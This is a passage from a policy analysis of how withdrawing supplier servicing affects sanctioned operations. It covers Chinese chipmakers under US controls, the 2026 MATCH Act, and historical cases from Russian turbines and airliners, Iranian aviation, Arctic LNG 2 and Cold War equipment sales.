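YMTC was also lucky in which engineers it lost. Flash memory stacks its cells vertically, so making it depends heavily on depositing and etching films and less on printing extremely fine patterns. American companies are strong in etching and deposition, but so are Chinese companies, whose technology ChinaTalk judges to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. YMTC could turn to Chinese suppliers for much of what it had lost, and American law did not stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing their machines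 at YMTC.

### SMIC, which kept its Dutch and Japanese engineers

The October 2022 rules restricted American toolmakers more than foreign ones. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories, even with employees who weren't American. ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China, but its Dutch and Chinese employees could continue. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including models the companies would no longer be allowed to sell there.

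SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip by the summer of 2022. In August 2023, less than a year after the rules came in, Huawei released a phone with a much more complex 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. SMIC has since moved on to AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend 950. It widely uses ASML scanners of the NXT:2000i class on its 7-nanometre lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

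Industry insiders put the yield of SMIC's approach at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At that yield, a factory has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer also takes more scanner time because it is exposed repeatedly.

SMIC's poor yield reflects the denial of EUV machines more than the loss of servicing. Making such fine patterns with DUV light is difficult even with full servicing, and SMIC still has ASML's support. Losing the American engineers may explain some of the poor yield, since KLA's machines are the ones that find defects. SMIC's case shows that a partial withdrawal, which leaves the most important supplier in place, doesn't stop production of advanced chips.

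### Why Jinhua stopped and the others did not

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC's advanced lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| American service ended | October 2018 | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Stage of the factory | Pilot line | Volume production | Early production at 7 nanometres |
| Who else left | Most of UMC's 300 engineers | No comparable group | No comparable group |
| Dutch and Japanese service | Of little use without materials | Still legal | Still legal |
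| Output before | 5,000 wafers a month | Established producer, monthly figure uncertain | A simple 7-nanometre chip |
| Output after | Due to stop by March 2019 | Over 10% of world NAND in early 2026 | AI processors, at about 40% yield |

The difference in maturity seems to matter most, because a company can replace the engineers who train its staff much more easily once the training is done. YMTC and SMIC had their own engineers who had run the machines for years and had seen most of the usual faults. Jinhua's staff were still learning from the people who left.

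Stockpiles probably helped too. The ban surprised Jinhua when it had only months' worth of materials. Other Chinese chipmakers saw what happened to Jinhua and had four years to prepare, though they do not publish how many spare parts they hold. State money is a weaker explanation, because all three companies had plenty of it. Jinhua could buy a factory with it, but five months was too little time to assemble a team that knew how to make DRAM.

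Three factories are a small sample, and BIS did not choose them at random. It restricted exports to Jinhua before the factory was ready because it wanted to keep the company out of the market. The cases fit the view that withdrawing engineers works best early, but they don't isolate the effect of the engineers' departure from that of everything else the suppliers withheld.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress concluded from SMIC's progress that Dutch and Japanese servicing left a gap in the controls. On April 2, 2026, a bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would press allies to close it. They also objected that American firms had given up servicing advanced Chinese factories while their rivals kept that business. According to ChinaTalk, servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income.

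The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines servicing very broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting, adjustments to the manufacturing process and advice on good maintenance, whether in person or remote. This goes far beyond the EAR's usual treatment of skilled work, under which an engineer may often repair a machine in China as long as he doesn't teach anyone anything. The original bill would require a licence to service any machine in a listed factory, and officials would have to refuse it.

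The Netherlands and Japan would first get a chance to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to their companies' machines, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology or parts. One method the bill's later versions suggest is to "clarify" General Prohibition Ten, which also forbids people to knowingly service smuggled AI servers.

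Both the deadline and the servicing provision changed as the bill moved through Congress.

| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing in listed factories |
|---|---|---|
| Original House bill, spring 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence needed, policy of denial |
| Senate bill | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence needed, policy of denial |
| House committee substitute, April | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed |
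| Text offered for the House defence bill, June | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed |
| Compromise reported in December | About eight months | US permission needed, no outright ban |

The softer House wording appeared in April in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It kept a presumption of denial for new equipment but did not apply one to the servicing licence. But it also requires officials to certify later that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that the presumption of denial for equipment also applies to servicing, or only that American and allied agencies should be equally strict. Tom's Hardware took the presumption of denial to cover servicing and spare parts as well.

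The list of companies also changed. The original bill automatically covered factories owned by SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the DRAM maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), as well as every Chinese maker of chip equipment. By June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the sponsor had replaced the five names with a reference to an earlier defence law that covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Huawei and Hua Hong were no longer named, but the new version would still cover any factory in China that makes advanced chips, so Huawei would benefit mainly at plants that make older chips. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's, are exempt. Another amendment removed a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which left DUV lithography as the main target.

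Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the MATCH Act would be in a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to approve attaching it to the final bill. According to Eastland, the negotiators had by then softened the servicing provision so that ASML and others would have to ask Washington for permission. Details could still change, because the leaders had not yet released the final text, both chambers had yet to pass the bill, and the president had yet to sign it.

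The Dutch government rejected the concession the next day. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said it still wanted to stop the bill and would look at ways to resist it if it became law, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Quell's (2026) *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* reports that he had told the Dutch parliament a week earlier that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The European Union's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. ASML could also face penalties in China, which in 2026 adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

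A licence requirement can slow a factory down, even though it is weaker than a ban. In 2025 the US government began to require approval for each purchase of American equipment by Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China. TrendForce cited a Korean newspaper's warning that this could delay equipment for routine maintenance by three to nine months. Samsung and SK hynix are friendly companies, so an application to service a scanner at SMIC would presumably take at least as long. A scanner that waits six months for a part is unusable for those months, just as it would be under a ban.

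### Would the machines stop within a year?

Supporters of the act expect a servicing ban to work quickly. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, expects Huawei's existing machines to become obsolete within a few years. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years.

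ASML and the Dutch government, by contrast, expect the restrictions to speed up China's development of competing technology. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, made this argument in October. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times goes further, saying that the abandoned scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The veteran says the company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data.

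FDD Action and ASML both have an interest in the outcome. FDD Action wants the bill passed, and ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk, and up to $9 billion for total Chinese sales at risk. ASML's warning about Chinese competitors might be right, but the company would have reason to give it even if it were wrong.

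Many of the engineers would stay if their employers left China, but the one-year forecast seems to be based on the assumption that they would leave too. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, sometimes through Chinese subcontractors, and these engineers could keep fixing the same machines for a higher salary. A ban would take away ASML's diagnostic software, its supply of parts and the specialists it flies in from the Netherlands for difficult jobs. These losses would be serious, but they would probably affect the hardest repairs first and leave local engineers able to do much of the routine work.

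Parts look like the bigger weakness. China does have a maker of excimer lasers, Beijing RSLaser, and unauthorised copies of many other parts circulate in the industry. Nobody outside the factories seems to know how well these would work in an ASML scanner that makes AI chips. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton would have to stop supplying lasers. Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and only some of them make advanced chips. If a quarter did, the other 255 would be a large reserve of parts, though models differ and stripping a scanner would leave one fewer to make car and phone chips.

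The deadline would help the factories too. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The factories could use those eight to ten months to buy parts, copy manuals and hire engineers. Before granting an extension, officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

The case for rapid Chinese substitution is weakest on lithography. The broker Bernstein estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. That is fast, but at the same pace of roughly three or four percentage points a year, they would need about another seven years to reach half. Progress also varies widely by type of tool. China's etching and deposition machines are good, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that anyone uses Shanghai Micro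 Electronics Equipment's most advanced lithography scanner in production.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028. This supports Dassen's point that expertise moves, but it weakens his argument against the act, because China recruited these engineers while ASML was still free to service its machines there. The Chinese government evidently wanted its own lithography even without a servicing ban. A ban might add urgency and would give Chinese toolmakers more customers who have no alternative, but it would speed up an existing effort rather than start one.

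A complete stop within a year therefore looks unlikely, though it could happen if lasers or another consumable part ran short. A slow decline seems more plausible, with more downtime and lower yields on the most demanding layers, and less trouble on older chips. Even a modest decline would matter for AI. If SMIC's yield on AI processors fell from 40% to 30%, it would get a quarter fewer working chips from the same number of wafers. The December compromise would have a smaller effect unless officials refused most applications.

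### From scanners to servers

An AI cluster is easier to keep running than a chip factory, mainly because a server either works or has a fault that somebody can usually find. A GPU does not need its maker to realign it every few weeks. When it breaks, the owner can replace it and send it to a repair shop in Shenzhen. Badly tuned software can slow a cluster down, as Lablup's eight-hour start-up showed, but tuning is the operator's job, and the manufacturer's field engineers have little to do with it.

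Spare servers are also much cheaper than spare lithography machines. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026, and the number in the country rose by at least about 170, which suggests a price of roughly $75 million each. That would buy about 250 H100 servers at $300,000 apiece. One breakdown removes 5% of the lithography capacity of a factory with 20 machines, but less than 0.1% of the capacity of a cluster with 1,250 servers. A cluster operator with a few spare servers may lose no capacity.

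Jinhua's experience applies more to newcomers than to established companies. An organisation that has just bought its first liquid-cooled racks and relies on visiting engineers to commission them is like a factory with a pilot line. If those engineers left in the first months, it could have a very expensive building that nobody there knows how to use. ByteDance is more like YMTC because it has its own experienced staff and can turn to several other companies.

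Local hiring matters for clusters as well, because a supplier that withdraws from China may simply put its Chinese engineers on the job market.

American restrictions on servicing chipmaking equipment could reduce the computing power of Huawei's clusters more than any ban on servicing the clusters themselves. No American rule can stop Huawei's engineers from helping its Chinese customers run their clusters. But new Ascend processors for those clusters come from SMIC, whose factories still rely on ASML, so restricting who may adjust ASML's scanners could limit the supply.

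## What happened to turbines, aircraft and machine tools after servicing stopped

Fujian Jinhua's chip factory stopped before it was fully running, while established chipmakers carried on. Power stations, airlines and machine shops under sanctions provide a longer test of whether established operators can keep going without the manufacturer. Russian owners have maintained Western turbines and airliners without the makers' help since 2022 or 2023, and Iranian airlines have lacked normal American support since 1979. These machines have fast-moving parts that wear out, and some can kill people when they fail, so their owners should need the manufacturer at least as much as the owner of an AI cluster does.

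### Four turbines in Crimea

In 2017 Russia moved four large Siemens gas turbines to Crimea, which it had annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Siemens had sold them for a power plant at Taman in southern Russia, and European Union sanctions barred EU companies from supplying energy technology to Crimea. Siemens sued its customer and refused to install or start the turbines. It told DW that it would not provide its usual expert help with installation and upkeep. This is one of the clearest known cases of withheld servicing, because the turbines had already arrived.

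UNIAN's *Russia will struggle to turn on Siemens turbines in sanctions-bound Crimea*, which carries a Reuters report from that summer, reports that most of the ten specialists Reuters interviewed thought Russians could start the turbines without Siemens. Russian power stations had already launched 18 of the same model, so some engineers had at least watched Siemens do it, and the project was recruiting them. But no Russian company had ever got a Siemens turbine working without the manufacturer, and the control system ran on Siemens' own software. The blades also needed replacing every three to four years, and no Russian company made compatible ones.

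Siemens had trouble even with its own affiliates. The builders first hired Interautomatika, a Russian company 45.7% owned by Siemens, according to Daily Sabah's *Firm part owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea* (2017). Siemens then got the firm's written promise to stop. EU sanctions did not directly bind the Russian subsidiaries of EU companies, much as the US-person rule does not bind an NVIDIA subsidiary incorporated in Singapore.

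The first turbine at the Balaklava plant, near Sevastopol, began continuous production in October 2018 and the second joined the grid that December, according to The Insider's *Strikes on Russian-built power plant equipped with Siemens turbines*. The Moscow Times' *Crimea Power Stations in Sanctions Row Could Face New Delay* reported that the builder had asked to postpone the project's second phase until March 2019. Balaklava and its sister plant near Simferopol reached full power that month. TASS put their combined capacity at 940 megawatts, about 90% of the region's consumption.

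About 15 months passed between the news that the turbines were in Crimea and the first regular electricity. The plants were still under construction for part of that time, so the lack of Siemens engineers probably delayed them by some months, and certainly not by several years.

The turbines then ran for almost eight years, until drones struck Balaklava in July 2026. At the replacement interval Reuters gave, the operators needed new blades by about 2022 and probably again by 2026. They must have bought, copied or refurbished some, or run the old ones well past their limit, but it is hard to find good public information on which they did. Pohorilov (2024), in *Russians report power cuts in part of Crimea*, reported that an emergency shutdown at Balaklava cut power to part of Crimea in January 2024. Fully serviced plants have emergency shutdowns too, so one incident is weak evidence about the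 quality of the maintenance.

Sudden damage may be harder to deal with than wear. Euromaidan Press' *Russia built Crimea's power grid on sanctioned Siemens turbines* argues that each strike does lasting harm because Russia cannot simply replace a turbine. Ukraine's special forces estimated that repairs could take two to five months if the July strike had damaged the pumps, according to *Thermal power plant hit in Sevastopol* (2026). Both sources side with Ukraine, but the reasoning is plausible because an operator can prepare for worn blades years ahead, but not for a wrecked turbine hall.

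### Russia's other large turbines

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian power stations had more than 100 foreign gas turbines, mostly from General Electric (GE) and Siemens. Gustafson predicted in *Vlad, what's your problem with gas turbines* (2022) that "the lights won't go out", but that modernisation would stall and Russia would need a decade or more to catch up. His forecast has held up well so far.

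Western turbine suppliers left Russia in stages. Interfax's *Inter RAO acquires power engineering assets of Siemens Energy in Russia* reports that in October 2022 Siemens Energy sold the Russian power company Inter RAO its 65% stake in STGT, a joint venture that built and serviced turbines near St Petersburg. GE kept servicing turbines until June 19, 2023, when wider American sanctions ended that work. GE also shut Russian operators out of its turbine monitoring system, according to Interfax's *GE stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* (2023). Its turbines in Russia had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. GE's joint venture with Inter RAO dropped plans to build turbines but kept a service centre, according to Interfax's *Inter RAO to retain servicing under GE JV*. The workshops of both ventures, and presumably many of their Russian staff, stayed after the Western companies withdrew.

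Some owners set up their own repair teams. Unipro, a large generating company, opened a repair centre after GE refused to service the combined gas and steam turbine units at two of its plants. By the end of 2023 the centre's staff had assessed the turbines at a plant in Surgut and cleared them to run until their next full inspection, and Russian factories had begun to copy parts that Unipro used to import (Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* summarises the company's account). The Energy Ministry also let owners postpone modernisation and run foreign turbines below their rated power. Running them this way reduces wear, but it makes the lost output hard to see because the turbines still count as working.

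In 2025 STGT serviced 34 large turbines, up from 31 in 2021. It restored about 4,500 components that year, and two power stations installed the first blades made to its own designs for F-class turbines, a particularly powerful type, according to www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026). A subsidiary of the state nuclear company Rosatom says it has fully replaced GE's and Siemens' engineers on four turbine models and has fewer emergency stops than before (Kommersant's *Специалисты «Росатома» заместили иностранный сервис турбин GE и Siemens*). Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and STGT's new blades have passed only intermediate inspections.

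Customers sounded less satisfied in 2024. In Tatarstan, an industrial region on the Volga, a deputy minister still listed the lack of maintenance for foreign gas turbines among the main risks to the energy sector. Realnoe Vremya's *Ammonia has Hitachi, Alabuga — GE* also quotes the technical director of the regional power company, who wanted Russian firms to make new parts, not only restore old ones, for the hot section, where burning gas drives the blades. Russian engineers evidently learned to inspect and repair these turbines within a year or two, but making the most demanding parts took longer.

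New turbines have been a much bigger problem than old ones. On November 30, 2026, an Energy Ministry official said that Power Machines, Russia's main turbine manufacturer, was late with 30 of its 36 contracted turbines. Generating companies had already abandoned 18 modernisation projects, about 3 gigawatts in all, and paid the fines, according to Interfax's *"Силовые машины" задерживают сроки по 30 законтрактованным турбинам из 36*. Companies had postponed 7.34 gigawatts of capacity by July 2025, according to Interfax's *Rescheduled electricity projects in Russia total 7.34 GW* (2025). Some deliveries were up to two years late.

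The industry minister blamed the delay on sanctions and broken supply chains. According to TASS's *Power Machines to supply 15 steam turbines, 8 gas turbines in 2027*, Power Machines said that the government had required Russian-made components and the foundries could not keep up with the orders. Rules on Russian content go back to 2017, so some of the delay would have happened without the war. The company delivered two gas turbines in 2025 and expected to deliver six in 2026 and eight in 2027.

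Help from abroad has been modest. In September 2025, three and a half years after the invasion, the Iranian company MAPNA delivered its first MGT-70 turbine to Russia as a substitute for Siemens machines (Aris, 2025, *Iran delivers high efficiency gas turbines to Russia*). *Why Iran's Gas Turbine Export to Russia Marks Strategic Shift* (Kesic, 2025) describes it as a reverse-engineered Siemens V94.2, the older name for the model in Crimea. Iran, which is also under sanctions, had learned the German design well enough to export it, but had sent Russia only one machine by then.

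### Western airliners in Russia

Airlines lost more than power companies did. In 2022 the United States, the EU and their allies banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus ended technical support. No other country makes comparable jets without Western components. Fortune (2022) reports that Chinese suppliers at first refused to sell parts for fear of sanctions, but that by June China's ambassador said they were ready to sell.

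Most planes in Russia kept flying after servicing stopped. Russian airlines carried about 95 million passengers in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024, roughly as many as before the invasion. Reliability seems to have declined earlier than traffic. Russia had 817 foreign-made airliners in April 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) found that at least 72 of them had since malfunctioned after unauthorised firms repaired them with parts of unknown origin. Foreign planes were involved in around 60% of incidents in the first eight months of 2023. Their share had never exceeded 40% before.

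Novaya Gazeta Europe counted more than 800 equipment malfunctions on Russian airliners that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier (The Moscow Times, *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025*, 2025). The count relies on a channel that monitors aviation incidents, so better reporting could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

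Long gaps between major inspections help explain why the trouble came late. An airliner needs a thorough inspection, called a C check, every 18 months to two years, and a much deeper D check every six to twelve years. A jet that had its D check in 2021 might not need another until the 2030s. Airlines also built up a stock of parts by dismantling aircraft. In 2025 Aeroflot agreed to take eight Boeings from a cargo airline solely for parts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025).

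Russia's civilian fleet did not shrink by more than half by 2026, although the same article reports a Ukrainian intelligence forecast that it could. Russia's aviation regulator said that airlines had retired 58 aircraft in 2024 and still had 1,138 planes (The Odessa Journal's *Russian airlines have lost nearly 60 aircraft*). If all 58 were planes, the fleet shrank by about 5% that year, and at that rate it would take more than 13 years to halve.

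Groundings have since become serious, though, and they vary widely between airlines. Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*, a travel site's summary of press reports, says about a fifth of Russia's fleet was grounded in 2026. That July, the charter airline Azur Air could fly only six of its 23 aircraft after inspectors found serious engine problems, and Nordwind had 12 of 27 out of service. CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) says about 10% of aircraft are normally in maintenance during the summer.

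Few replacement aircraft have arrived. Russian manufacturers delivered one of the 15 airliners planned for 2025, according to *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft*, by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine. It also cites a forecast by the Russian regulator that airlines will retire 339 aircraft by 2030. Only about 109 of these are foreign aircraft that Russia cannot fully service. The other 230 are Soviet aircraft between 40 and 60 years old, which airlines would have to retire anyway.

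So far the worst accidents have not involved the aircraft that lost Western support. The deadliest Russian airliner crash of 2025 killed all 48 people on board a Soviet-designed Antonov An-24 in the far east of the country.

### Iran's airliners since 1979

Iran shows how long a determined owner can keep aircraft flying after servicing stops, and what condition the fleet ends up in. The United States has blocked most sales of aircraft and parts to Iran since the 1979 hostage crisis, with brief exceptions. The ban also covers Airbus jets because they contain many American components.

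Iranian mechanics kept old aircraft flying for decades with parts from middlemen and other planes. In January 2019 Iran's Aseman airline flew what was probably the world's last scheduled passenger service on a Boeing 727, which Boeing stopped making in 1984. But in 2021 an official of Iran's airline association said that more than half of the country's roughly 330 airliners stood idle, mostly for lack of engines and other parts. A large part of the fleet had become a source of parts for the planes still flying.

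The 2015 nuclear agreement briefly allowed Iran to buy new aircraft. Iran Air ordered about 200 and received 16, three from Airbus and 13 turboprops from the European maker ATR, before American sanctions returned in 2018. Iran could repair its old jets without American consent but needed that consent to replace them with modern ones.

The effect of sanctions on safety is hard to measure. Iran's accident record is poor, but one of its worst crashes, which killed 168 people in 2009, involved a Russian-built Tupolev that American rules did not stop Russia from supporting. Weak regulation and the age of the aircraft must explain part of the record.

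In December 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 operated by the airline Norwegian landed in Shiraz, Iran, with an engine problem on its way from Dubai to Oslo. Norwegian had money, trained mechanics and Boeing's full support, but sanctions complicated the delivery of parts, and the plane stayed there for ten weeks.

### A gas plant without its contractors

Arctic LNG 2 is a plant in northern Siberia that cools natural gas into a liquid for shipping. Its owner, Novatek, planned three production lines (trains). After the invasion, the French engineering company Technip Energies left the project in the first half of 2023, according to LNG Prime's *Technip Energies completes Arctic LNG 2 exit*. The American company Baker Hughes withdrew its project engineers and stopped supplying turbines. It also suspended its service engineers at two working plants, Yamal LNG and Sakhalin-2 (Kubny 2023, *Chinese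 technology to power Russian Arctic LNG plant*).

Those two decisions are useful to compare because the same supplier left established plants and an unfinished one at about the same time. Yamal LNG, which Novatek also controls, produced more than its rated capacity in 2024, but Arctic LNG 2 fell far behind. Novatek had to redesign the second train to run on electric motors, powered by a Chinese-built plant with 24 Harbin Guanghan turbines (gCaptain's *U.S. Sanctions Fail to Stop Chinese Power Plant Delivery*). High North News' *Russian LNG 2 Construction Yard Welcomes Final Module* reports that hundreds of Chinese workers arrived at the yard, probably to help install the turbines.

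The second train loaded its first ship in September 2025, more than a year after tugs brought it to the site. gCaptain's *Russia Opens New Production Line at Sanctioned Arctic LNG 2* attributes the initial start-up problems partly to the change from gas turbines to electric motors. Radio Canada International's *Construction of Arctic LNG platforms resumes as China-made modules arrive in Belokamenka* reports that Novatek had planned to finish the third train in 2025, but contractors abandoned the yard in autumn 2024 and work resumed only when modules arrived from China. The Chinese module builder Wison, however, announced in June 2024 that it would quit its Russian projects, according to Gas Processing News' *China's Wison New Energies to quit Russian projects* (2024).

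Yet the plant's most visible failure, sitting idle, happened mainly because nobody would take its gas, not because engineers had been withdrawn. The first train was ready in December 2023 but had exported nothing months later, because Novatek lacked ships that could sail through ice (High North News' *Russia’s Novatek to Complete Arctic LNG 2 by 2026 Despite Sanctions*). Production stopped in April 2024, restarted in the summer and stopped again in October. Humpert links the October halt to Western sanctions. Eight cargoes had left since August, but Russia did not find its first buyer until a year later.

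### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and arms factories depend on them. The German-Japanese manufacturer DMG MORI stopped doing business in Russia in 2022 and closed its factory in Ulyanovsk. Like some of its competitors, it fits machines with a device that detects when an owner moves them. The machine then will not run until the manufacturer unlocks it, so the manufacturer can first check who has it and where it is.

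A lock of this kind means that a machine needs a service visit before it can be used after a move. This can make smuggling or reselling the machine much less attractive, but has no effect if the machine stays where the manufacturer installed it. DMG MORI says it is fitting the device more widely and inspects customers when they ask for parts or service. The company admits it cannot rule out illegal deliveries to Russia by third parties. Reliable figures on how many Russian owners have defeated the locks are hard to find.

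In the first year, the loss of service was a nuisance for Russian arms makers. Kalashnikov, which used Japanese and German machines, reported difficulties with supply, maintenance and servicing in 2022 and announced that it would make some machine tools itself, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group. A year later, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, concluded in *German machines that produce weapons for the Russian Federation* (2023) that Russia was still maintaining and buying German machines. The agency had a reason to stress this because it wanted to shame the manufacturers, but Grothe reached a similar conclusion in a separate investigation, *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (2024).

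The machine-tool maker DMG MORI had 135 employees in Russia in 2021. Leave Russia, a database that tracks foreign companies' exits, reports that former employees now supply machine tools to Russian defence firms. China filled much of the remaining gap in supply, and its monthly exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose about tenfold between early 2022 and mid-2023. The Chinese machines are generally less precise, which matters much more for aircraft engines than for artillery shells.

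### Two Cold War sales

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, the United States banned exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The main target was a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres, planned to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. British, Italian and West German companies were using GE rotors to build turbines for its compressor stations. In June 1982, President Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology.

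The allies refused to comply. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and the other two governments encouraged theirs to do so. GE had already shipped some rotors, a French licensee could make more, and the Soviet Union installed its own turbines in some of the stations. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, and the first gas reached France at the beginning of 1984, roughly on schedule. The withdrawal of American suppliers did little to delay the project because European companies already had too much of their knowledge.

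In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, Toshiba Machine of Japan delivered large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad between 1982 and 1984, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The yard used the machines to shape submarine propellers, which make less noise when their surfaces are smoother. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls, and the companies had lied on their licence applications.

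Staff from the suppliers travelled to Leningrad to help install the machines, and the yard had them working by about 1984. A Soviet team might have managed alone, but it would have had to learn an unfamiliar nine-axis machine with no one to ask. The visits did not help Western governments monitor the machines, because the suppliers took part in the deception. Those governments found out only after a former employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom in late 1985. A Cray engineer in Israel was likewise a useful source of information only while Cray was willing to report honestly.

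### The cases together

| Case | What suppliers withdrew | Who joined | After about a year | After several years | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens turbines in Crimea, 2017 | Installation, start-up, parts | Siemens | Not yet running | Ran for almost eight years | Russian engineers |
| Large foreign turbines in Russia, 2022–23 | Servicing, parts, monitoring | GE, Siemens and others | Running, some at reduced power | Still running, but new turbines up to two years late | Former joint ventures, owners' own staff |
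| Western airliners in Russia, 2022 | Support, parts, new aircraft | Practically all makers | Most flying, with more incidents | About a fifth on the ground in 2026 | Middlemen, dismantled aircraft |
| Iran's airliners, 1979 | Support, parts, new aircraft | Practically all Western makers | Still flying | More than half idle by 2021 | Middlemen, old aircraft |
| Arctic LNG 2, 2022 | Engineers, turbines, contractors | Most Western contractors | Redesign under way | Two of three trains working | Chinese equipment and workers |
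| Machine tools in Russia, 2022 | Servicing, parts, new machines | Most Western and Japanese makers | Maintenance difficulties | Still in use and on sale | Ex-employees, Chinese machines |
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | Turbine parts | United States only | Ban already over | Gas flowed in 1984 | European companies |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1982–84 | Nothing | Nobody | Installed with suppliers' help | In use | None needed |

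When suppliers withdrew, they delayed new installations more than they stopped existing machines. Russia's old turbines kept running while new ones arrived up to two years late, and the existing Yamal LNG plant ran normally while the new Arctic LNG 2 was delayed. The pattern was the same in chipmaking, where Jinhua had only a pilot line and YMTC had a working factory. This is probably because a running machine already has operators and usually a stock of parts, whereas a new installation needs everything at once.

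Existing machines declined where parts wore out and no one else could make replacements. Airliners are the clearest case, but their decline took years, too slow for a planner who wanted results within one. Four years after Boeing and Airbus left Russia, its airlines could still fly about four-fifths of their aircraft.

Third-country suppliers decided only some of these outcomes. European companies saved the Soviet pipeline, and Chinese ones supplied the equipment that Arctic LNG 2 lacked, but nobody outside Russia is known to have started the turbines in Crimea. The decline has been steepest for airliners, for which no third country had a full substitute to sell. The number of suppliers who join a ban therefore seems to matter most when the target needs a new machine or a part that only a few factories can make.

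### Servicing, parts, money and markets

None of these cases isolates the effect of losing servicing, because suppliers nearly always withdrew their engineers and parts together, and governments usually cut off finance, insurance or customers at the same time. An engine at Azur Air might stay broken for lack of a specialist, a replacement fan blade or a bank willing to handle the payment, and the grounding statistics would be the same in each case.

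Crimea comes closest to a clean test of how long a refusal to install and start turbines can delay a project, because the turbines were on site, the state was paying and the region badly needed the electricity. Fifteen months is therefore a reasonable upper limit for how long the refusal delayed Russia. The limit would be too low for a new design in a country where nobody had seen such a turbine started, because this was a mature model that Siemens had been building with a Russian partner, and many people in Russia had seen one start.

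Spare capacity also hides losses. Gustafson expected Russian demand for electricity to decline for years, so a delayed power station would do little harm. Russian airlines lost their routes to the EU and the United States in 2022, so they needed fewer planes and could take some apart for parts. The same shortage of parts would have caused more trouble in a country with a growing economy and full access to foreign airports.

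The choice of cases also makes withdrawing service look less effective than it is. Governments withdraw suppliers from targets they care about, and those targets tend to be rich or determined enough to cope without them. Russia has a large engineering industry, whereas a small country might never have got four stranded turbines running. Threats that work leave no case to study, because a buyer who expects to lose support may never order the machine. Journalists also write about smuggled turbines that power a city, but hardly ever about equipment left in a warehouse because nobody can make it run.

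Much of the evidence also comes from parties with a stake in it, such as Russian companies that say they have replaced Siemens and Ukrainian intelligence, which says Russian aviation is about to collapse. The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interest, such as the Russian Energy Ministry's admission that 30 of 36 turbines were late.

### From a turbine to a training cluster

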